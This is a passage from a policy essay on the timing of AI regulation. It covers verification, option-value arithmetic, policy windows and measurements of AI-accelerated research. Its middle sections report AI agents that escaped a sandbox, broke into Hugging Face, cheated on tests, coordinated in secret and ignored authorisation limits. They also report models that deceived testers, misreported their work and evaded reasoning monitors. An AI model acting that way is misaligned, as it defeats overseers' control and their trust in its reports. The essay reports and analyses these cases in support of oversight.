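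Ball's first priority was a way to check the companies' claims. The California and New York laws leave each company to write its own safety policy, and California's already required OpenAI to follow the one it had published. But neither law provides for anyone to verify that companies follow their policies. Ball compares this to making Walmart publish its accounts without an auditor. Within a day of OpenAI releasing a new model that month, a campaign group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the California law, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute.

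Early drafts of both state laws required audits but didn't say who could be an auditor, who would judge the auditors, or how the auditors would stay financially independent of the companies. Legislators removed the provisions, and in February Ball thought this was probably for the best. He expected the time for independent verification to come within a year or two, and by November he supported compulsory audits. His timing differs from Amodei's, but both men held off from binding rules while the details were unclear, then supported some in the same year.

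Checking whether a company keeps its promises requires much less foresight than deciding what it should promise, which makes verification a good candidate for an early rule. But a company with a weak safety policy can pass every check. Ball says verification could also fail if the cost keeps new companies out, the industry captures the auditors, or the checks become a box-ticking exercise. He suggests that insurers could demand verification even without a law, and discloses that he holds a small stake in an AI insurance company.

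### Slow adoption and quick misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the deadline is much further off than most of the industry believes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers develop a new method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations eventually change how they work, which is the slowest step. When electricity arrived, factory owners used it to replace steam and gained little. They took about 40 years to rebuild their factories to take advantage of electricity's ability to deliver power wherever a machine needed it.

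The pace of improvement also depends on how much harm mistakes do. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data for the next version. But their development has taken more than two decades because developers could not put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road to collect data faster.

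If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, lawmakers do not have to settle everything before a model is finished. In a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many later opportunities to intervene. They expect this to remain true even if AI systems start to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. A cleverer model would still need somebody to give it access to a laboratory or a bank account. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

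*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) acknowledges that misuse is an exception to the pattern of slow adoption. A company has to redesign jobs and retrain staff before it gains much from AI, but a criminal can start using it right away. AI companies are another exception. They adopt their own models faster than anyone else, so slow adoption in the rest of the economy does not protect against accidents inside them. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, so the break-ins did not depend on customers adopting the agents.

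Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years been far better than unaided people at finding certain security flaws. Defenders used the same tools to repair their systems. A government could pay for similar work in hospitals, schools and power grids, or require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI.

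Advocates of waiting argue that restricting the models themselves would buy a few months at most, because rivals and open-weight models catch up quickly. It could also repeat the mistake the US government made when it tried to control the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking.

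This is a strong argument against relying on one kind of early rule, but it gives governments no reason to wait. If criminals will have a dangerous capability within months, hospitals need better defences now. A government that follows Kapoor and Narayanan's advice on restrictions but not on resilience will be badly exposed. They admit that the US government has done little about resilience, and they could find no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and audits.

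They also allow that they could be wrong about the pace. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one, though he said he was not losing sleep over it (published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam offers a reason for such calm in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. An estimate like his may justify a longer wait, but it is a poor reason to do nothing in the meantime.

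### What an option is worth

Anyone who waits hopes to learn something but risks losing the chance to use it. Economists can weigh the two against each other. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined the decision whether to develop wild land. Officials can preserve the land this year and still develop it next year, but they cannot do the reverse. If they expect to learn more, they should count the loss of that choice against developing now. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called its option value.

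Suppose a dam would be worth 60, and an untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. If officials must choose today, they should build the dam, because the valley is worth only 50 on average. If they can find out the valley's value first, they will keep it when it is worth 100 and build the dam when it is worth nothing, which gives them 80 on average. The chance to wait is therefore worth 20, less whatever they lose by getting the dam later.

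Option value is a reason both to wait before regulating AI and to regulate it early. A law that legislators cannot easily repeal limits later choices, and so does a model that nobody can recall. A small calculation can illustrate the trade-off, but its numbers are invented, so only the way they interact is informative.

Suppose the chance of a serious danger from AI is 0.1, and the loss is 100 if it strikes with no rules in place. Introducing rules costs 2. Early rules are clumsy and avert 50 per cent of the loss, while later rules benefit from better knowledge and avert 90 per cent. The chance that it becomes too late to introduce the later rules is q.

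Acting now costs 2 for the rules plus a one-in-ten chance of losing the remaining 50:

2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7

Waiting costs nothing if the danger turns out not to exist. If it exists and the window is still open, the rules cost 2 and society loses 10, which makes 12. If it exists and the window has closed, society loses 100. The expected cost is therefore:

0.1 × [12 × (1 − q) + 100 × q] = 1.2 + 8.8q

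Acting now costs less than waiting only if q is greater than about 0.66. On these numbers, someone who thinks there is an even chance that the window will close before later rules can be made should still wait, because early rules are expensive for what they achieve here and have a 90 per cent chance of being unnecessary. If early rules averted 80 per cent of the loss, acting now would cost only 4 and would be the better choice whenever q exceeded about 0.32. Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about how good the first rules would be.

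A third possibility is to spend a little now to keep later action possible. Suppose q is 0.6, and that spending 0.3 on preparation cuts q to 0.3. Waiting then costs 1.2 + 8.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 4.14, compared with 6.48 without preparation. That is also much less than the cost of acting now with the clumsy rules, though acting now with the better early rules would still cost slightly less, at 4. Preparation might mean hiring officials who understand the technology, setting up a testing laboratory, or drafting a law in advance. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for policies that keep options open. It assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do.

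The calculation so far assumes that early rules are permanent, but the history of the EU AI Act does not support this. If legislators can introduce rules now and improve them later at a further cost of 2, when the danger proves real and the window is still open, the expected cost becomes 3.2 + 3.8q. The table compares this with the other two choices.

| Chance that the window closes first (q) | Permanent rules now | Wait | Rules now, revised later if needed |
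|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 3.84 | 4.34 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 6.48 | 5.48 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9.12 | 6.62 |

Rules that legislators can revise are better than waiting once q exceeds 0.4, while permanent rules are better only once q exceeds 0.66. The argument that early rules outlast the reasons for them therefore partly supports writing them differently, with sunset clauses, thresholds that officials can adjust, and reviews at fixed dates.

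### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation favors waiting partly because it assumes the government always discovers in time whether the danger is real. In practice, the first unmistakable sign could be the disaster itself. If a real danger gives clear warning only half the time, the expected loss from waiting rises to 5.6 + 4.4q, and acting now with the clumsy, permanent rules is better once q exceeds about 0.32. This is why transparency laws and incident reports matter, though they help only if companies themselves know about the danger.

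The rules could also cost much more than 2. The clumsy rules reduce the expected loss by 5, so if they cost more than that, acting now is worse than waiting, however soon the window closes. Ball's fear of a ban that delays new medicines follows this reasoning. A duty to report incidents would cost much less than a ban, so the case for adopting it early is easier to make.

High stakes favour early action only to a limited extent, although people who expect a catastrophe may answer that the stakes outweigh all such costs. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the point at which acting now is better falls from 0.66 to about 0.47, and no loss, however large, brings that point below 0.44. This is because later rules are more effective in this example, and effectiveness matters more as the loss grows.

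Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 0.1. According to the summary of their essay in the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis, such as the records insurers use to set prices. The objection is fair, but a government that waits is still making a judgement, even if it uses no numbers. It is acting as if the danger is improbable, the first rules would be poor, or there will probably still be time to govern AI later. It should be able to say which of these it believes.

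The estimate of q is no firmer, and q depends partly on what governments and companies do. If a government waits, the industry may grow rich enough to defeat any later law. If it acts early, it may gain skilled staff and better information, which would make its later rules more effective, or it may provoke a backlash that makes later rules impossible. The calculation also adds everyone's losses together, so it doesn't show whether the people who benefit from waiting are the ones who would suffer if waiting goes wrong.

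It also gives the window a single closing date, although the technical, organisational and political windows can close at different times.

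## The case that there is no single deadline

Political opportunities to regulate AI can also recur. A government that misses one can prepare for the next, so people who expect another opportunity will be less alarmed by talk of a last chance.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how such opportunities arise. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington to find out why governments suddenly take up an idea after ignoring it for years. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics, which he called streams, develop largely separately. Problems gain or lose attention. Specialists work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. Politics shifts with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when someone can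 bring the three together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work with Kingdon's framework, describe this window as an often fleeting opportunity.

Kingdon built on an earlier theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model of 1972. In that model, problems and solutions often exist independently and combine unpredictably, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). A serious problem may therefore go years without a law, and a modest proposal may pass because its supporters had it ready at the right moment.

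A crisis can create a chance to act by drawing attention to a problem that voters and officials had neglected. But attention fades, officials leave, and a government may take one small step and consider the matter settled. People with a proposal have to be ready before that happens.

Kingdon's policy windows are shorter than the governance window, which depends on how hard it is to change the way developers build AI. Several policy windows could open and close while AI is still easy to change. One could also open too late, when lawmakers agree but can no longer change much.

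### What the break-in changed

The crisis of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped an environment designed to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to cheat by looking elsewhere for answers to the tasks, some of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they pooled their discoveries on an improvised message board, though some refused to take part.

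OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. The company also had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI believes the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Outsiders have checked only part of this account, because OpenAI asked METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to examine just the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

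The company responded within weeks. It quarantined the research model that was mainly responsible, paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and moved staff to safety and security work. It now requires the reasoning monitors whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. It is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. When one of the most severe alarms goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

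The new controls were soon tested. On 20 September another research agent got around the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in July, when the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alarm led OpenAI to them. But stopping the run took much longer than 30 minutes, which would have broken the company's rule if this alarm counted among the most severe.

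OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it barred these models from the internet, set teams of agents to attack its defences, and repaired the flaws they exposed. METR and Redwood found other weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

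A crisis can therefore change a company's practices faster than any legislature could. But OpenAI decided how long each pause lasted and what would end it, and it could relax the new controls as quickly as it introduced them.

### Congress misses one deadline

The break-in also contributed to the public debate that led to the employees' letter and Amodei's call for a slower pace. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

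For a few days Congress seemed likely to act. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. By 16 September, however, the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy thought that only his own proposal, requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems, could pass soon. At about the same time, The Indian Express said that a window had just opened.

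The newspaper was writing about public attention, while the reporters in Washington were writing about the legislative calendar. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was clear and proposals were plentiful, but the political conditions for action were missing. President Trump favoured "self-policing", and in late September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies.

Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the prospects for federal rules changed again. By 4 December, AP was reporting on proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, though lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas should become law. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation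 In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, is more cautious because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

The September deadline was real, but it applied to one Congress and one election. This only weakly supports Kingdon's view that chances return, since Congress has yet to pass a law as a result. His framework is also hard to refute, because his followers can say that the streams came together if Congress passes a law in 2027, or that one was missing if it doesn't. The framework is more useful as advice to have a detailed proposal ready, since senators were still negotiating theirs two months after the break-in.

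### A model that OpenAI held back

Companies can also decide not to release a model after they have trained it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, gone beyond what testers had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

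Some of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults may have been a side effect of an improvement, since the model was less likely to give up before completing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to find the cause and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI could therefore still protect the public from the model's faults after it was too late to train it differently from the start.

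OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length, puts the new model roughly level with the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting, so the delay had not fully solved that problem. The new model was also better at evading the reasoning monitors in some tests, and it was the first that OpenAI released with a "High" rating for its ability to help improve AI.

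### Whether a system is ever finished

Someone could conclude from all this that AI systems are never finished. A company can retrain, replace or withdraw a model, so each release is a new chance to fix problems. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Some changes don't require retraining. When OpenAI repeated the July tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

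OpenAI also has evidence that it corrected a problem between one model and the next. After the break-in, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released the improved model less than two months after the break-in.

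The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite in a different test. It placed models in simulated cybersecurity exercises, also without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and recorded how often they completed an unauthorised attack on the supply chain of software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute cautioned that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, a developer that measures only the fault it has just repaired could easily miss a closely related one. A new release can introduce faults as well as remove them, and faster development would mean more releases with less time to work on each.

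The argument also assumes that the company still controls the model. A developer cannot recall published weights, so people can keep using an old version after a safer one comes out. It also cannot rely on the protections that worked so well around ChatGPT, because anyone running a private copy can leave them out. OpenAI expects open models to match the capabilities of its July agents soon. Releasing further open models would not give developers a second chance, because any dangerous ones already released would remain available.

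Even when a company keeps a model on its own computers, replacing it does not always remove its faults, because the successor can inherit them if the old model helped to train it.

### Whether it is already too late

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that people could control an AI far more capable than themselves, however early they started. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people cannot fully predict what such a system would do, or understand a complete explanation of why it did it. He also sees a conflict within the idea of control, because the more a system corrects for bad orders, the less its users are in charge. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway. A car that acts on its own view of the passenger's interests may instead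 drive to a gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise.

If Yampolskiy is right, building oversight in early would not make superintelligence safe, though it might still help with weaker systems. The best technical reply comes from Stuart Russell, who limited his own warning about losing control to the current approach to AI. "The Off-Switch Game", which he wrote with colleagues, shows that a machine unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose the machine is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the user knows which outcome to expect and can stop the machine, the average rises to 6, because the user allows only the good action. A machine that cares about the user's interests should therefore not disable its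 off switch.

This shows that a machine can pursue a goal and still accept correction, but not that developers can build such a machine. The user has to judge well, and the machine has to remain uncertain in the right way. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and some continued after reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised.

Even if nobody can control superintelligence, people can still decide not to build it. Yampolskiy opposes building it, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban. Someone who thinks there was never a chance has to argue that competition makes such restraint impossible. OpenAI's pauses and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra count against the idea that companies have no choice. But they caused delays of only weeks, so they are poor evidence that a permanent ban would hold.

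### When the next crisis comes

People who see a deadline can accept almost everything in Kingdon's account. They reply that a crisis helps only if people can still act on the system when the crisis comes. In July, OpenAI could quarantine the model because it still controlled the weights. Investigators could reconstruct what happened partly because the agents had recorded their reasoning in words people could read. Staff could pause training because they were still in charge of it.

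None of this is certain to last. The National Law Review warns that, under recursive self-improvement, the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one. People also have to notice the crisis to respond to it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm, and none of the agents had alerted a researcher. If the agents had chosen a less watchful target, the political debate might have started much later.

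A calculation with invented numbers shows how a hidden deadline changes the value of repeated chances. Suppose a crisis opens a policy window once a year, and each time there is a one-in-four chance that lawmakers adopt effective rules. If people can always act on the systems, rules will almost certainly come in the end. Now suppose that each year, before the crisis, there is also a 20 per cent chance that people lose that ability for good. If P is the chance that effective rules ever arrive in time, then:

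P = 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75 × P)

This makes P exactly 0.5, so even with an unlimited supply of crises, lawmakers would have only a 50% chance of acting in time. If they had better proposals ready and doubled their chance of success in each crisis, P would rise to about 0.67. Halving the yearly risk of losing control instead would raise P to about 0.69.

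## How much of AI development people still direct

The yearly risk of losing control in that example is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But companies and outside researchers have begun to measure how much of AI development people have handed over to AI systems.

Building a frontier model involves choosing problems, designing experiments, writing code, running experiments, reviewing results and approving a release. AI does far more of some of these jobs than of others. Most published figures on AI's share of this work come from Anthropic, which released many of them in June 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that they are self-reported and unaudited.

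### Writing code and running experiments

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits until February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, and it thinks this understates Claude's share because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the figure at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

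In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and found that they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their tasks to Claude, mainly the tedious ones (Shibu, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, 2025).

Productivity has probably risen much less than Claude's share of the code, because Claude also writes code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, so it didn't save the company four years. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

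Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still infers from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A simple calculation could give a figure of about that size. If code counts for a third of research output, in the sense that output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, then eight times as much code doubles output even if nothing else has sped up. The inference assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked his maths but no second human did.

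AI is strongest at running experiments when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the results. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These gains depend on how slow the code was to begin with, so nobody should expect a real training run to speed up by 52 times. But the two models' results can still be compared because the task stayed the same.

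### Designing experiments and choosing problems

In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents designed every experiment in their study of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

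Choosing what to try next requires more judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

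Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice could have been better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had already made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If those two rates held generally, at least two-thirds of a researcher's choices would need to have room for improvement for the model to choose better more than half the time. Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. The test also doesn't show whether a model would have chosen the right investigation to begin with, and Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

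In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. A Claude model also judged whether Claude had succeeded on the most open-ended coding tasks, where Anthropic reported a success rate of 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. These ratings may be accurate, but a Claude model could miss the same errors as the Claude model it is judging.

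### Reviewing results and approving releases

If an engineer merges eight times as much code and spends the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the review time. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

The automated Claude reviewer is meant to help review code. When Anthropic tested it on old changes to its code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool is useful alongside people. The test provides much less evidence about whether it could replace them, because Anthropic didn't count the bugs that people had caught and Claude would have missed.

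People also need to stay good at reviewing. According to Shibu, many of Anthropic's engineers worried in the August 2025 survey about losing deeper skills, including the ability to critique code. One said learning was harder when Claude could easily give the answer.

Executives still approve releases, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that they can refuse. But they rely on tests to judge models, and that evidence can get worse even while people keep the final decision. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements between models, according to Benzinga (2026).

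### Why employees' estimates are unreliable

When asked how much faster they work with AI, people give large numbers that are hard to interpret. An alternative is an experiment in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) ran one, but developers became reluctant to include tasks they might have to complete without AI. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Such an experiment probably leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most, and so underestimates its effect.

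Surveys may overstate AI's contribution. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they had in mind METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, although the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward interpretation of the claim, that AI helps as much as giving every employee four working hours for each hour they now have, including for meetings and thinking. Its author thinks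 it very unlikely that AI helps that much.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, the average gain employees reported in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, was around 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees gave quick answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey did little to support the report's conclusions.

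Still, employees could be 12 times as productive at part of their work while the company developed AI only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made about 55 per cent of the development process 12 times as fast and left the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, at its old speed.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the speed of the whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

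The published study centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

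The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that "messy" tasks may not show the same acceleration. Most of the work people still do is messy, so the estimate may not apply to it.

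Part of the evidence comes from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. If he is right, governments can't rely on released models to judge how fast AI is improving.

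### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People could have invented such models without help from AI.

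Some sceptics say the acceleration comes simply from Anthropic buying more computing power. METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. That does not rule out growth in the computing power used to run models, which Dean Ball stresses in Hyperdimensional. Those models write Anthropic's code, design its experiments and produce its training data.

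Ball's point changes the explanation, but it doesn't refute METR's point. If Anthropic runs ten times as many copies of Claude, AI is still doing the extra work, but the company needs money and chips to keep adding copies. Progress might then slow when investors stop paying for more. Governments could also influence the pace through chips, which are easier to track than ideas.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. His reason is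 plausible, but also convenient for a company with competitors. A regulator could read the evidence in confidence, which would meet McCandlish's concern and give the public somebody other than METR to rely on.

Anthropic's statements over these months are hard to reconcile. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall. In September, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least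 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

Some of METR's staff think Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, including Ajeya Cotra, who bases her view on the study and the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A safety rule that depends on such a threshold is only as good as the measurement, and here Anthropic wrote the rule, collected the data and decided what the public could see.

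### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company could double its research speed with the help of AI and then stay at that speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to speed up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR published in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of how AI may speed up AI research, and whether the feedback could be strong enough to continue by itself.

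AI's help with research will accelerate progress only if good ideas stay fairly easy to find. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes 12 months to double in capability and that each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next will take 9.6 months and the one after that 7.7. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, the next will take 14.4 months and the one after that 17.3.

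METR's study measures how much faster Anthropic now improves its models, but not how much harder each further improvement is to find. A doubling of speed therefore doesn't show whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. If Ramez Naam's calculation is right, the loop is still far too weak to do so. But METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the study and is not confident in its assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

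### How much time is left

METR's study led several forecasters to expect full automation much sooner. The most detailed revision comes from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described superintelligence arriving in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Under their earlier model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them.

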